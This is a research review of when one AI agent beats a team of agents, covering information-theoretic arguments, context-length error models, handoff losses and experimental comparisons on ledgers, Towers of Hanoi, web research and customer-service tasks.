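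Intermediate results can provide feedback on partial progress when a problem otherwise gives none. Danhofer and colleagues show that a learner can master any efficiently computable function if it gets training examples for each of the small functions that make up one decomposition of that function. For parity, the examples could include whether the count of 1s is odd or even after each bit. They conjecture that step-by-step reasoning helps language models in the same way, because each step is simple enough to learn. A model can write all these steps in one context, so it can break a problem down without any information barrier between the pieces.

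### Finding the boundaries

Whether a problem comes apart also depends on how we describe it. Take the cost

$$C(x,y)=(x+y-10)^2+4(x-y-2)^2.$$

The best value of $x$ depends on $y$ and vice versa, so two people who each controlled one variable would have to keep consulting each other. If they instead controlled the sum $s=x+y$ and the difference $d=x-y$, one could choose $s=10$ and the other $d=2$ independently, which gives $x=6$ and $y=4$. Any quadratic cost with a single best point can be split this way, however many variables it has. But whoever chooses the combinations has to know how each variable interacts with all the others, and dividing the problem was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

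People rarely start with an overview of the whole problem. Egidi and Marengo argue in *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability* that someone who can't handle a whole problem has to guess how to divide it, and that the guess will almost inevitably ignore some of the links and build errors into the solution. Better coordination among the parts doesn't fix these errors, because they come from where the boundaries were drawn. To show why a good description of the problem matters, they imagine monkeys producing a line of Shakespeare by chance. With pencil and paper, the monkeys have practically no chance. With a typewriter they will occasionally produce a word, and with tiles that have English words on them they may produce a short sentence. But whoever made the tiles had to know the words, and the typewriter rules out a drawing by Leonardo, which a monkey with a pencil could in principle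 produce.

Even when the pattern of links is known, finding the grouping with the smallest treewidth can take impractically long in a large network, since the general problem is NP-hard. A function may also have many different decompositions, and Danhofer and colleagues consider finding the right one the main difficulty in training. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026) derive limits on the prediction error of networks that learn such functions, and these limits do not grow explosively with the number of variables. But such guarantees assume that training finds weights close to the best possible ones.

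Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, built target functions, most with eight inputs, out of small random functions and trained networks on only the inputs and outputs. Fully connected networks needed more examples than networks whose connections followed the true structure, so it helps to know in advance how a function divides.

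Zhou and colleagues then let the networks learn their own wiring. Each unit had a position in an imaginary three-dimensional space and was connected only to units in the next layer within a fixed distance. Training moved the units around while it adjusted the weights. On one tree-shaped target, this closed 51% of the gap in learning efficiency between the fully connected network and the one with the true structure. Learned wiring helped most when the target consisted of independent modules. Random sparse wiring did worse, so having fewer connections was not enough by itself. When the target was a single function of all eight inputs, the fully connected network performed best.

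The same method also did well outside these artificial functions. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to predict what would happen next in 17 simulated control, navigation and robotics tasks, and networks that learned their wiring beat fully connected ones on 16 of them. When the method was compared with a wider range of alternatives, its advantage was least consistent on tasks where many joints moved together or a robot handled an object. This gives Drexler some support, since most of these physical tasks had structure that a learner could use. But the simulators supplied neat variables such as positions and speeds, so the networks did not have to find a good description of each task entirely on their own.

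A learner can therefore find at least part of a good division while solving the problem. In these experiments, the learner was an integrated system trained end to end, and any separation between its parts resulted from that training.

### What a black box has to contain

Drexler's claim that a black box must reproduce the structure of its task is stronger than his claim that tasks have structure. In the example of the chain of 30 decisions, a program that finds the answer in 116 steps has to follow the chain, but one that checks all billion combinations gets the same answer without using the links. A black box has to follow the structure of its task only to the extent that it lacks the resources to do the task another way.

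Small neural networks can evidently do a task without dividing it into orderly parts. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied pictures from Picbreeder, a system in which people breed images by repeatedly choosing the ones they like. The evolved networks that draw a skull or a butterfly have orderly, reusable parts. Ordinary training can produce a network that draws almost the same skull, but its internal features are usually fragmented and entangled, and slightly changing one weight tends to distort the picture incoherently. Even when Do and colleagues kept the evolved wiring and retrained only the other weights, the orderly structure only partly returned.

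It returned more clearly when they removed units that nearly duplicated one another, but only if the network had the right number of layers for the picture. To measure this, they changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. After three standard methods of removing connections, no weight passed the test.

Each of these networks had to draw only a single picture, so reusable parts would have helped them little. A system that runs a chemical plant has to cope with new products, new prices and broken pumps, and keeping these separate would help it handle combinations it hasn't met before. That makes Drexler's claim more plausible for large, varied tasks than for drawing a single picture. But even then, a system could work on chemistry and accounting in separate parts and still let each part read everything in the other.

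## Whether withholding information can improve reasoning

Access to more information provably does not harm an ideal reasoner on average, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. An accounting component that reasoned ideally, for example, would do no worse on average if it could read all the chemists' notes. Language models, however, tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up, so a barrier that keeps out irrelevant material might help them.

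### The value of free information

Suppose the component that chooses a car's engine can pick a small one or a large one, and the car's body is equally likely to be light or heavy. A small engine is worth 10 in a light body and nothing in a heavy one, while a large engine is worth 6 in either. If the component knows nothing about the body, it should choose the large engine and get 6. If it can look at the body first, it will choose the small engine for a light body and the large one for a heavy body, for an average of 8. Looking would gain nothing if the large engine were better in both bodies, but it can't lower the average, because the component can always make the choice it would have made without looking.

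The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. If $u(a)$ is the value of an act $a$, and $e$ is the evidence, then

$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e]\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

On the left, the reasoner sees the evidence first and can pick a different act for each result, while on the right it has to pick one act for all cases. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended the argument to uncertain evidence.

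The theorem is about averages, so a true fact can still mislead someone on a particular occasion. It also assumes that the reasoner maximises expected value and revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, that looking takes no time, effort or money, and that looking doesn't change the thing the reasoner is trying to find out. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't extend to reasoners with imprecise beliefs, such as a belief that the chance of rain is somewhere between 20% and 60%.

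According to Wheeler, the traditional view is that apparent exceptions always involve a hidden drawback to learning. If so, anyone arguing for withholding information from a reasoner has to identify that drawback. For a language model, it is mostly the errors that extra reading causes, since the reading itself takes little time.

### Why a summary can't improve on its source

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. If someone writes a summary from a history, with no other information about the answer, the history is at least as useful as the summary for any decision. Conversely, if nobody could produce source A from source B in this way, A is better than B for some decision.

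The data processing inequality makes a similar point about quantities of information. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ a message based on $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ is the amount by which reading $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and

$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C).$$

If eight answers are equally likely and the context determines which is correct, the context contains 3 bits of information about the answer. A message based on that context can't contain more information about the answer, however well written it is.

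Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to language models. A single agent has all of $C$ when it answers, while a team's final agent has only the messages $M$. The single agent could write the same messages itself and then answer as the team would, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the team's.

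The proof assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its context. It also compares the best possible ways of answering, with no limit on computation, although the paper's title refers to equal budgets. A real agent that imitated a team would have to spend part of its budget writing the team's messages.

In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a more general version. They model a team as a network in which agents receive evidence, send one another limited messages and finally choose an action. Unless some agent brings in new information from outside, the network can't outperform an ideal decision maker who has the same evidence. They also show that if a forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, the expected loss from communication is $I(Y;H\mid M)$, the information about the answer $Y$ that was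 in the evidence $H$ but is missing from the final message $M$.

This is a problem for teams in which a planner, a worker and a critic all work from the same documents. Ao and colleagues illustrate the point with eight scheduling problems. A planner that had only short reports from several sources solved five of them, and a reviewer with the same reports also solved five. A reviewer that could request the complete records solved all eight. The planner's decisions were already the best anyone could make from the reports, so thinking more about the reports couldn't help.

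An agent that runs its own search or test brings in new information, so a team of such agents can outperform a single agent that never searched. But the single agent could have run the same searches, and then the theorem would apply again.

### A test with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require using several facts in sequence. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored an average of 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, while the teams averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. Teams did better than the single agent with a limit of 100 tokens, but that was too little for either to reason usefully.

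With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and three of the teams nearly caught up, at 42.0% to 42.3%. In these three, the agents all worked on the same question, either independently, in different roles or as debaters. The two teams that split the question into smaller ones were still behind, at 39.9% and 38.7%. This suggests that dividing the problem lowers the score more than adding agents does.

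The single agent and the team that worked through sub-questions in sequence also made different mistakes. On the harder set of questions, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent alone was right on 124 questions and the team alone on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed, but it also led the team away from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team had written down the correct answer but didn't give it as its final answer.

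These questions are short, so a single agent has little context to mishandle. To create a harder case, Tran and Kiela damaged the text before the model Qwen3-30B read it. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal, but the single agent stayed ahead when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. Irrelevant sentences are probably closest to the clutter that a long task leaves in an agent's context, so the reversals are weak evidence about long tasks.

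### When errors grow with context

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, start from the assumption that Tran and Kiela make and relax it. In their model, a task is a chain of $L$ steps, and it fails if any step fails. The probability $\varepsilon(c)$ that a step fails rises with the number of tokens $c$ in the context. They measure losses as

$$g(c)=-\ln\bigl(1-\varepsilon(c)\bigr),$$

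so that the losses of separate steps add up, and a total loss of $G$ means a success rate of $e^{-G}$.

A single agent starts with $c_0$ tokens of instructions and gains $k$ tokens at every step, so its total loss is

$$G_{\text{single}}=\sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c_0+kt).$$

In a divided system, a new agent takes over after every few steps. It starts with only the instructions and a summary of $s$ tokens, which keeps its context short, but each handoff adds a loss $h$ because the summary leaves out some information.

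Their example is reconciling a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400 and a summary takes 300. A handoff adds a loss of 0.02, and the loss per step is $g(c)=0.002+0.000005\,c$. A fresh agent therefore fails on about 1% of transactions, while a single agent fails on 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Anchan and Sen chose these values to be plausible and didn't measure them.

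If every agent handles just one transaction, and $\lambda$ is the increase in loss per token of context, division wins when

$$\tfrac12\lambda kL>h+\lambda s.$$

The left side is roughly the average extra loss per step from the single agent's growing context. The right side is the loss from a handoff, including the effect of reading the summary. In the ledger, $0.001\,L$ must exceed 0.0215, so division is better when there are at least 22 transactions.

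Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, however. For long tasks the best number of steps per agent is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, or 4.5 here. With five transactions per agent, division does better on tasks with as few as 8 transactions.

| Transactions | Single agent succeeds | New agent for every transaction | New agent for every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
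| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

At 100 transactions, the single agent succeeds about 2 times in 100,000, and a group of agents that handle five transactions each succeeds about 16 times in 100. If errors didn't depend on context length, $\lambda$ would be zero, every handoff would only lower the chance of success, and the single agent would do better at any length. Tran and Kiela's proof covers this case.

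In Simon's building, thermometer readings from another room were redundant but harmless, whereas in this model redundant readings make mistakes slightly more likely, as every token in the context does.

### Measuring the two losses

Anchan and Sen list earlier evidence that context length causes errors. In one test with 32,000 tokens of context, eleven of thirteen models scored less than half of their short-context score. In another, accuracy declined with length even when the model found the relevant passage. Another study found that errors already in the context make new ones more likely. But the decline varies a lot between tasks and models.

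Whether withholding information helps can also depend on what counts as an error. In a pilot with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, Anchan and Sen placed irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6% from about 100 to 63,000 tokens. But the share of replies missing the answer line that the instructions required rose from zero to 25.5%. Most of these replies gave the correct number somewhere else. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix this more easily than dividing the work.

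The same model then reconciled computer-generated ledgers, one transaction at a time. Some transactions released money set aside earlier or reversed an earlier payment. These gave only an ID number, so the model had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. The share of steps with errors rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000.

To measure the loss from handoffs, they ran twelve transactions and then the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The model actually made fewer errors after reading the note, 2.0% against 5.2%. After adjusting for the shorter context, they estimated a loss of 0.036 per handoff. Both systems also worked through the same 100 ledgers of each length, with five transactions per agent in the divided system. From the single agent's error rates in these runs and the measured handoff loss,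 Anchan and Sen calculated how often each system should succeed:

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

(These rates leave out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong as well. Division also won when the measure was whether the final balance was exactly right.)

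The predictions for the divided system come within 9 percentage points of its results. The calculation used none of those results, so this is a stronger test than fitting a curve to them. The single agent's predictions are a weaker test, because its error rates came from the same runs. Anchan and Sen predicted that the divided system would start to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions, but they tested nothing shorter than 20, so they haven't confirmed the crossover. The handoff loss is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18. Anchan and Sen settled some details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete. The divided system also used extra tokens for its notes, though at 100 transactions both systems generated about the same number in total.

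The task also suits handoffs unusually well. Releases and reversals refer back at most twelve transactions. Agents were told to record the balance, everything still set aside and the last twelve transactions, so a note that followed the instructions contained nearly everything the next agent could need. An agent in the middle of an unfamiliar project usually doesn't know in advance what will matter later, as the experimenters did here.

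### When messages leave out too much

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to describe the balance between clutter and lost information without assuming a particular task. They first prove that a team with unlimited messages can reproduce any single agent, because each agent can send its whole context to the next. Any effect of separate contexts must therefore come from what the messages leave out.

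Let $M$ now be the full context of one agent, $m$ its message to the next, $X$ the next agent's instructions and $Y$ the result it should produce. The relevant information lost is

$$\Delta=I(M;Y\mid X)-I(m;Y\mid X),$$

and Yu and colleagues define the gain from using the message instead of the full context as

$$G=H(M\mid m)-\beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $H(M\mid m)$ is the amount of context the message removes, and the weight $\beta$ represents the capability of the next agent's model. They assume that stronger models have a higher $\beta$, because clutter harms their performance less and they can make more use of details.

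This follows from the information bottleneck, an older method for finding short descriptions that remain useful for predicting something. The method minimises

$$I(M;m)-\beta\,I(m;Y\mid X),$$

which counts every bit that a message retains as a cost. Subtracting the value for a real message from the value for the full context gives the formula for $G$, and no further fact about language models enters the proof. The theorem therefore assumes that removing context is beneficial. It doesn't show that a positive $G$ means more correct answers.

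Yu and colleagues also did not measure $\beta$, which they call a qualitative parameter. They used the structure of each task, not data, to judge how much its messages would lose. Without a value for $\beta$, the formula can't predict a result. Suppose a message removes 10,000 bits of old context but loses 5 bits that specify a date. The message helps if $\beta$ is below 2,000 and hurts if it is above, and nobody knows which is true for a given model.

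Their experiment is more informative, because it compares three arrangements:

- A single agent does the whole task in its own way.
- A single agent follows a fixed series of sub-steps, with everything so far in its context.
- A team follows the same sub-steps, but each agent has its own context and receives only a message.

The difference between the last two isolates the effect of the barrier. The 18 comparisons come from three models and five sets of tasks, one of them scored in two ways. The table shows the team's gain, in percentage points, over the single agent with the same sub-steps. The weakest model is on the left.

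| Task | What later agents need to know | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Web research | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans, common-sense checks | Which cities to visit | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | Details of several products | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Travel plans, hard constraints | Facts about the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
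| Office tasks | Exact dates, names and records | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

Separate contexts helped in 13 cases and hurt in 5. All three models did worse on the office tasks, and the strongest model also did worse on shopping and hard travel constraints, where the other two improved. Only two of the losses are large. Each of the other three amounts to at most three of 210 office tasks or less than one of 100 shopping tasks.

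Gains should shrink steadily as models get stronger, if Yu and colleagues are right about $\beta$. They did so only for chores and web research. In the other four rows, the middle model had either the largest gain or the largest loss. (The weakest model produced almost no valid travel plans under any arrangement, so it had little room to show an effect.)

Part of the barrier's measured benefit is recovery from harm that the sub-steps caused. On household chores with worked examples, the weakest model succeeded 67.9% of the time when it worked in its own way, 48.5% with the sub-steps in one context, and 67.9% again with separate contexts. Without examples, the two weaker models did better on chores as a team than as a single agent working in its own way. The team beat that single agent in only 10 of 18 comparisons, four of six with the weakest model and three of six with each of the other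 two.

The messages sometimes mattered little. When the experimenters removed the object's location from the messages about household chores, again without worked examples, the two weaker models lost only 1.5 points each. The fresh context evidently helped these models much more than the message did.

The largest loss is fairly easy to explain. For one trip with a $1,400 budget, the experimenters didn't give the budget to any of the agents that chose flights, rooms, restaurants and sights. With the strongest model, the team's plan cost $1,599, while the single agent saw the budget and stayed within it. A slightly longer message could have included the budget, so the loss may reflect this particular interface more than barriers in general.

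In an office task, one agent had to look up information and another had to create a task due "next Friday". The first agent turned the phrase into the wrong date and passed on only that date, so the second could not notice the mistake.

### What changes as models improve

Anchan and Sen expect a single agent to become the better choice for longer tasks as models handle long contexts better. By their formula, if $\lambda$ were half as large, single-step agents would start to do better on the illustrative ledger at 42 transactions instead of 22. This reason for barriers weakens as models improve, unless tasks lengthen at about the same rate. It can strengthen again if agents read more at each step. If every transaction added 2,000 tokens instead of 400, single-step agents would do better from 5 transactions.

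Stronger models probably also write better summaries, which makes handoffs less harmful. If $h$ and $\lambda$ both fall by half, the crossover stays at 22, though the choice matters less because both arrangements fail less often. Where the crossover moves depends on whether models improve faster at using long contexts or at summarising them. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the use of long contexts is improving faster, but those results come from only three models and from messages in a fixed format.

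The available measurements don't settle this for the best current systems. Anchan and Sen's 2026 ledger results come from gpt-oss-20b, a small model that they ran at a low reasoning setting, and the older studies they cite cover models such as GPT-4o. To find out whether the leading models of late 2026 still benefit from handoffs, someone would have to measure both $\lambda$ and $h$ for them on long tasks.

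### Leaving information unread

A single agent can also keep its context short by summarising its work and clearing the context. Anchan and Sen's model counts such an agent as a divided system because it incurs the same handoff loss. The barrier then runs between earlier and later stages of the agent's work. The argument doesn't require the stages to specialise, and in the ledger experiment every agent had the same weights and the same job.

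A system can also keep contexts short without making the rest of the information unavailable. In another of Ao and colleagues' experiments, each specialist read one record and sent a coordinator a single yes-or-no fact from it. There were six records on average, and the coordinator could ask to see any of them in full. It got all 24 assignments right after asking for between 1.0 and 1.6 records on average, depending on which fact the specialists had reported. The coordinator's context stayed short, but it succeeded only because it could open a record whenever the reported facts weren't enough.

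## Experiments comparing one AI agent with several

The ledger experiment isolated the effect of a long context, but replacing one agent with a team usually changes more than context length. Five agents can divide a job or attempt the same part several times, and each sees only some of what the others find. A team may therefore gain from the division of work, the extra attempts or the barriers between its contexts, and we can't tell from its score alone which of these helped.

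### What a fair comparison holds fixed

It is easy to mistake extra samples for teamwork. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If five copies answer independently and the majority wins, the chance of a correct answer rises to

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.6^{\,i}\,0.4^{\,5-i}\approx 0.68.$$

The five copies score 8 points higher than a single answer, even though they don't divide the work or communicate. A fairer comparison is with one agent that answers five times and takes a majority vote, a method called self-consistency.

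Both sides also need the same model, tools and information. For example, a team whose instructions explain how to do the task has an advantage over a single agent that must work it out for itself.

Tokens are harder to equalise because they can be counted in more than one way. A model rereads its context at every step, so it reads far more than it writes. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) found in a pilot that a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Each agent in a team rereads its own instructions, so a limit on total tokens would mostly penalise the team for rereading. Yang and Shi therefore limited only the tokens that agents wrote, including hidden reasoning and messages to one another. Other researchers match the number of steps or compare costs in dollars. Anchan and Sen trace much of the disagreement about multi-agent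 systems to differences in what each side holds fixed.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

The broadest comparison is the one by Kim and colleagues, since published in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The weakest included GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

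- In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

There are 260 configurations instead of 270 because Anthropic retired one model before the last two sets of tasks. The table shows the average success rate across models.

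| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, scoring 66%, and on web research, scoring 35%. Every kind of team did worse on crafting and software repair. Across all six sets of tasks and all four kinds of team, performance changed by an average of −0.3% relative to the single agent, but the changes ranged from −70% to +81%.

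The agents' step-by-step records help explain the extreme results. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third crafted the wall. In financial analysis, by contrast, separate agents could examine the news, company filings and operations at the same time.

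Even in finance, about 70% of the gain didn't depend on coordination. Independent teams, whose agents never exchanged messages, scored about 20 points higher than the single agent, while centralised teams scored 28 points higher. The independent teams probably did better than the single agent because several searches cover more material than one.

Giving every system the same token budget also affects these results. Each kind of system used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial on average, but the single agent took 7.2 turns and a centralised team took 27.7, so the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team had about 170. A team with a larger budget might do better, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

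The largest effects were in the same direction for all three model families. In finance, centralised teams raised the success rate from 28% to 74% for Google's models, from 28% to 64% for Anthropic's and from 47% to 79% for OpenAI's. All three families did worse as teams on the crafting task.

### A threshold at 45%

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with 20 coefficients to all 260 results. It explains 37% of the variation in performance among configurations held out of the fit, or 41% if each model's capability is measured on the tasks themselves. It also correctly predicts the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a rule based only on capability.

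The details of coordination contribute little to the first of these figures. A much simpler equation, using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, already explains 36% of the variation. The held-out configurations came from the same six sets of tasks, so the 87% doesn't measure how well the equation would choose for a new kind of task.

The best-known result from the equation is a threshold. Let $N$ be the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and $P_1$ the single agent's success rate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Two terms of the equation determine the threshold:

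$$0.040\,N-0.236\,P_1N.$$

Adding agents raises this sum only if $P_1$ is below $0.040/0.236\approx0.17$, which corresponds to a single-agent success rate of about 45%. The rule is therefore to consider a team when a single agent succeeds less often than that.

This threshold is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same set of tasks. Kim and colleagues present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an architecture and say it isn't a universal principle.

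The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work. But each result used only 20 problems, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The prediction also concerned the best of the four teams, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate true performance.

Yang and Shi point out another statistical trap. If a single agent gets lucky on a set of problems, its score is too high and the team's gain over it looks too small. Gains will then seem to shrink as single-agent scores rise, even if they really don't. Let $\beta$ be the true slope of the gain against capability, and $\lambda$ the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences. The measured slope will be about

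$$\lambda\beta-(1-\lambda).$$

With $\lambda=0.8$ and no true effect, it is −0.2. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing a team's gain on one set of tasks with the single agent's scores on a different set.

### A million moves without an error

Drawing many more extra samples makes a far more extreme division possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $D$ disks takes at least $2^D-1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models working alone were reliable only up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed with more.

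Meyerson and colleagues asked each agent to make a single move. The agent received a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier history, and returned its move and the new position. Several agents answered independently for each move, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because these were wrong more often. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, completed all the moves without an error.

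The votes did much of the work. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), then a lead of $k$ votes gives the correct result for all $s$ moves with probability

$$\left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right]^{-s}.$$

If $p$ is 0.999, roughly the success rate for answers of normal length, one answer per move has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

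Dividing the task would therefore have failed without voting, but it made voting practical. If each agent had to make 5,000 moves in a row, fewer than 1 in 100 of its answers would be entirely correct, and a vote would need an enormous number of samples. When each answer contains only one move, a few samples are enough.

The information barrier between the agents is separate from the voting. The error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, presumably because no agent had to read a longer history. Comparing this run with one in which agents vote on each move but see the full history would show how much the barrier contributed.

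Voting also requires the agents' errors to be mostly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, no position had an error in both. But one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, so some positions are much harder for the model than others.

The puzzle suits this method very well. Every agent received a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The current position contains nearly everything relevant about earlier moves, so the handoff can be short and still complete. The strategy allows only one correct move at each step, so the system can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly. A half-finished research project usually has none of these properties.

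Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as solving a problem that no single agent can solve. This applies only to agents without tools, since a short program can solve the puzzle. They excluded tools to study how reliably models carry out a known plan.

### Teams that design themselves

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that automatically design teams of agents and decide how to divide the work. They compared these teams with a single model that answered five times and took a majority vote. On science questions, software repair and web research, voting generally matched or beat the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The teams had a clear advantage only on very hard mathematics, and only with the stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

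Many of the designs amounted to voting. In one framework, agents running on GPT-5 immediately agreed unanimously in more than 90% of cases. Replacing that framework's specialised roles with identical assistants raised accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%. In another framework, half of the 14 final designs ran one prompt three times and combined the answers.

To test whether the choice of tasks explained the poor results, Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that should suit a team of agents. Each problem contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The system has to work out when each investor could have reached a certain profit or loss, and which investor did so first or last. With GPT-5, five-sample voting solved 57.0% of these problems. The best automated framework solved 6 percentage points more, at nearly twice the cost.

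A team of agents that the researchers designed by hand solved 96.5%, for about the same cost as voting. One agent turned the question into a structured form. For each investor, a second agent looked up the relevant prices, and a third, which saw only those prices, did the calculations. Ordinary code passed the results along and made the final comparison. The design followed Anthropic's January 2026 guidance, which recommends using several agents where separate contexts bring a clear benefit, such as keeping out irrelevant information, working in parallel or specialising.

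The gain of almost 40 points could have come from the hand-designed team's shorter contexts, from the code that made the final comparison, or from the plan, which was written by people who had built the task and knew how to divide it. One agent with the same plan and code might have closed much of the gap. Still, the hand-designed team's lead over the automated ones suggests that a good division can help a great deal and that current systems are bad at finding one.

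### One agent with a library of skills

A single agent can also follow a division of labour inside one context. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) converted the roles in three small teams into "skills", written instructions that one agent selects as it needs them. For school mathematics, a team of three agents broke the problem down, solved it and checked the answer. The single agent did all three steps in one reply, under separate headings.

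| Task | Team | One agent with skills | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 56% |
| Short programs | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 84% | 88% | 58% |

The middle row is weak evidence about quality, since Li checked only whether the programs had valid syntax. The other two rows suggest that for easy tasks like these, the roles were useful at most as instructions, and splitting them among different agents mainly added cost. All the results come from GPT-4o mini, an old, small model.

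Li also sets out the conditions for an exact conversion. The agents must all use the same model, their messages must fit into a sequence, and each agent's output must depend only on a history that everyone shares. This excludes teams whose agents hold private information and teams that rely on independent samples. A single context therefore can't fully imitate information barriers or extra samples, though dividing a task into roles doesn't require a second agent.

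A large library makes it harder for the agent to choose the right skill. Li tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that selection stayed accurate up to a critical size, then became much worse. That size probably varies between libraries, because the errors came largely from skills with similar descriptions. Selection improved when the agent chose a broad category first and then a skill within it. This creates a mild information barrier, since the agent no longer has to compare the descriptions in every category at once, but it still does the work in one context.

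### Agents that talk to customers

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in a setting that Kim and colleagues hadn't covered. The agents helped simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company, while following each company's written policy. Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a centralised team built from the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on policy. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation.

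The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it lost by an average of 28 percentage points. The rule predicts that a team will do better when the single agent scores below 45%, but in the two combinations where the single agent was clearly below that threshold, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. The rule correctly predicted all ten losses above the threshold, but so would a rule that one agent is always better.

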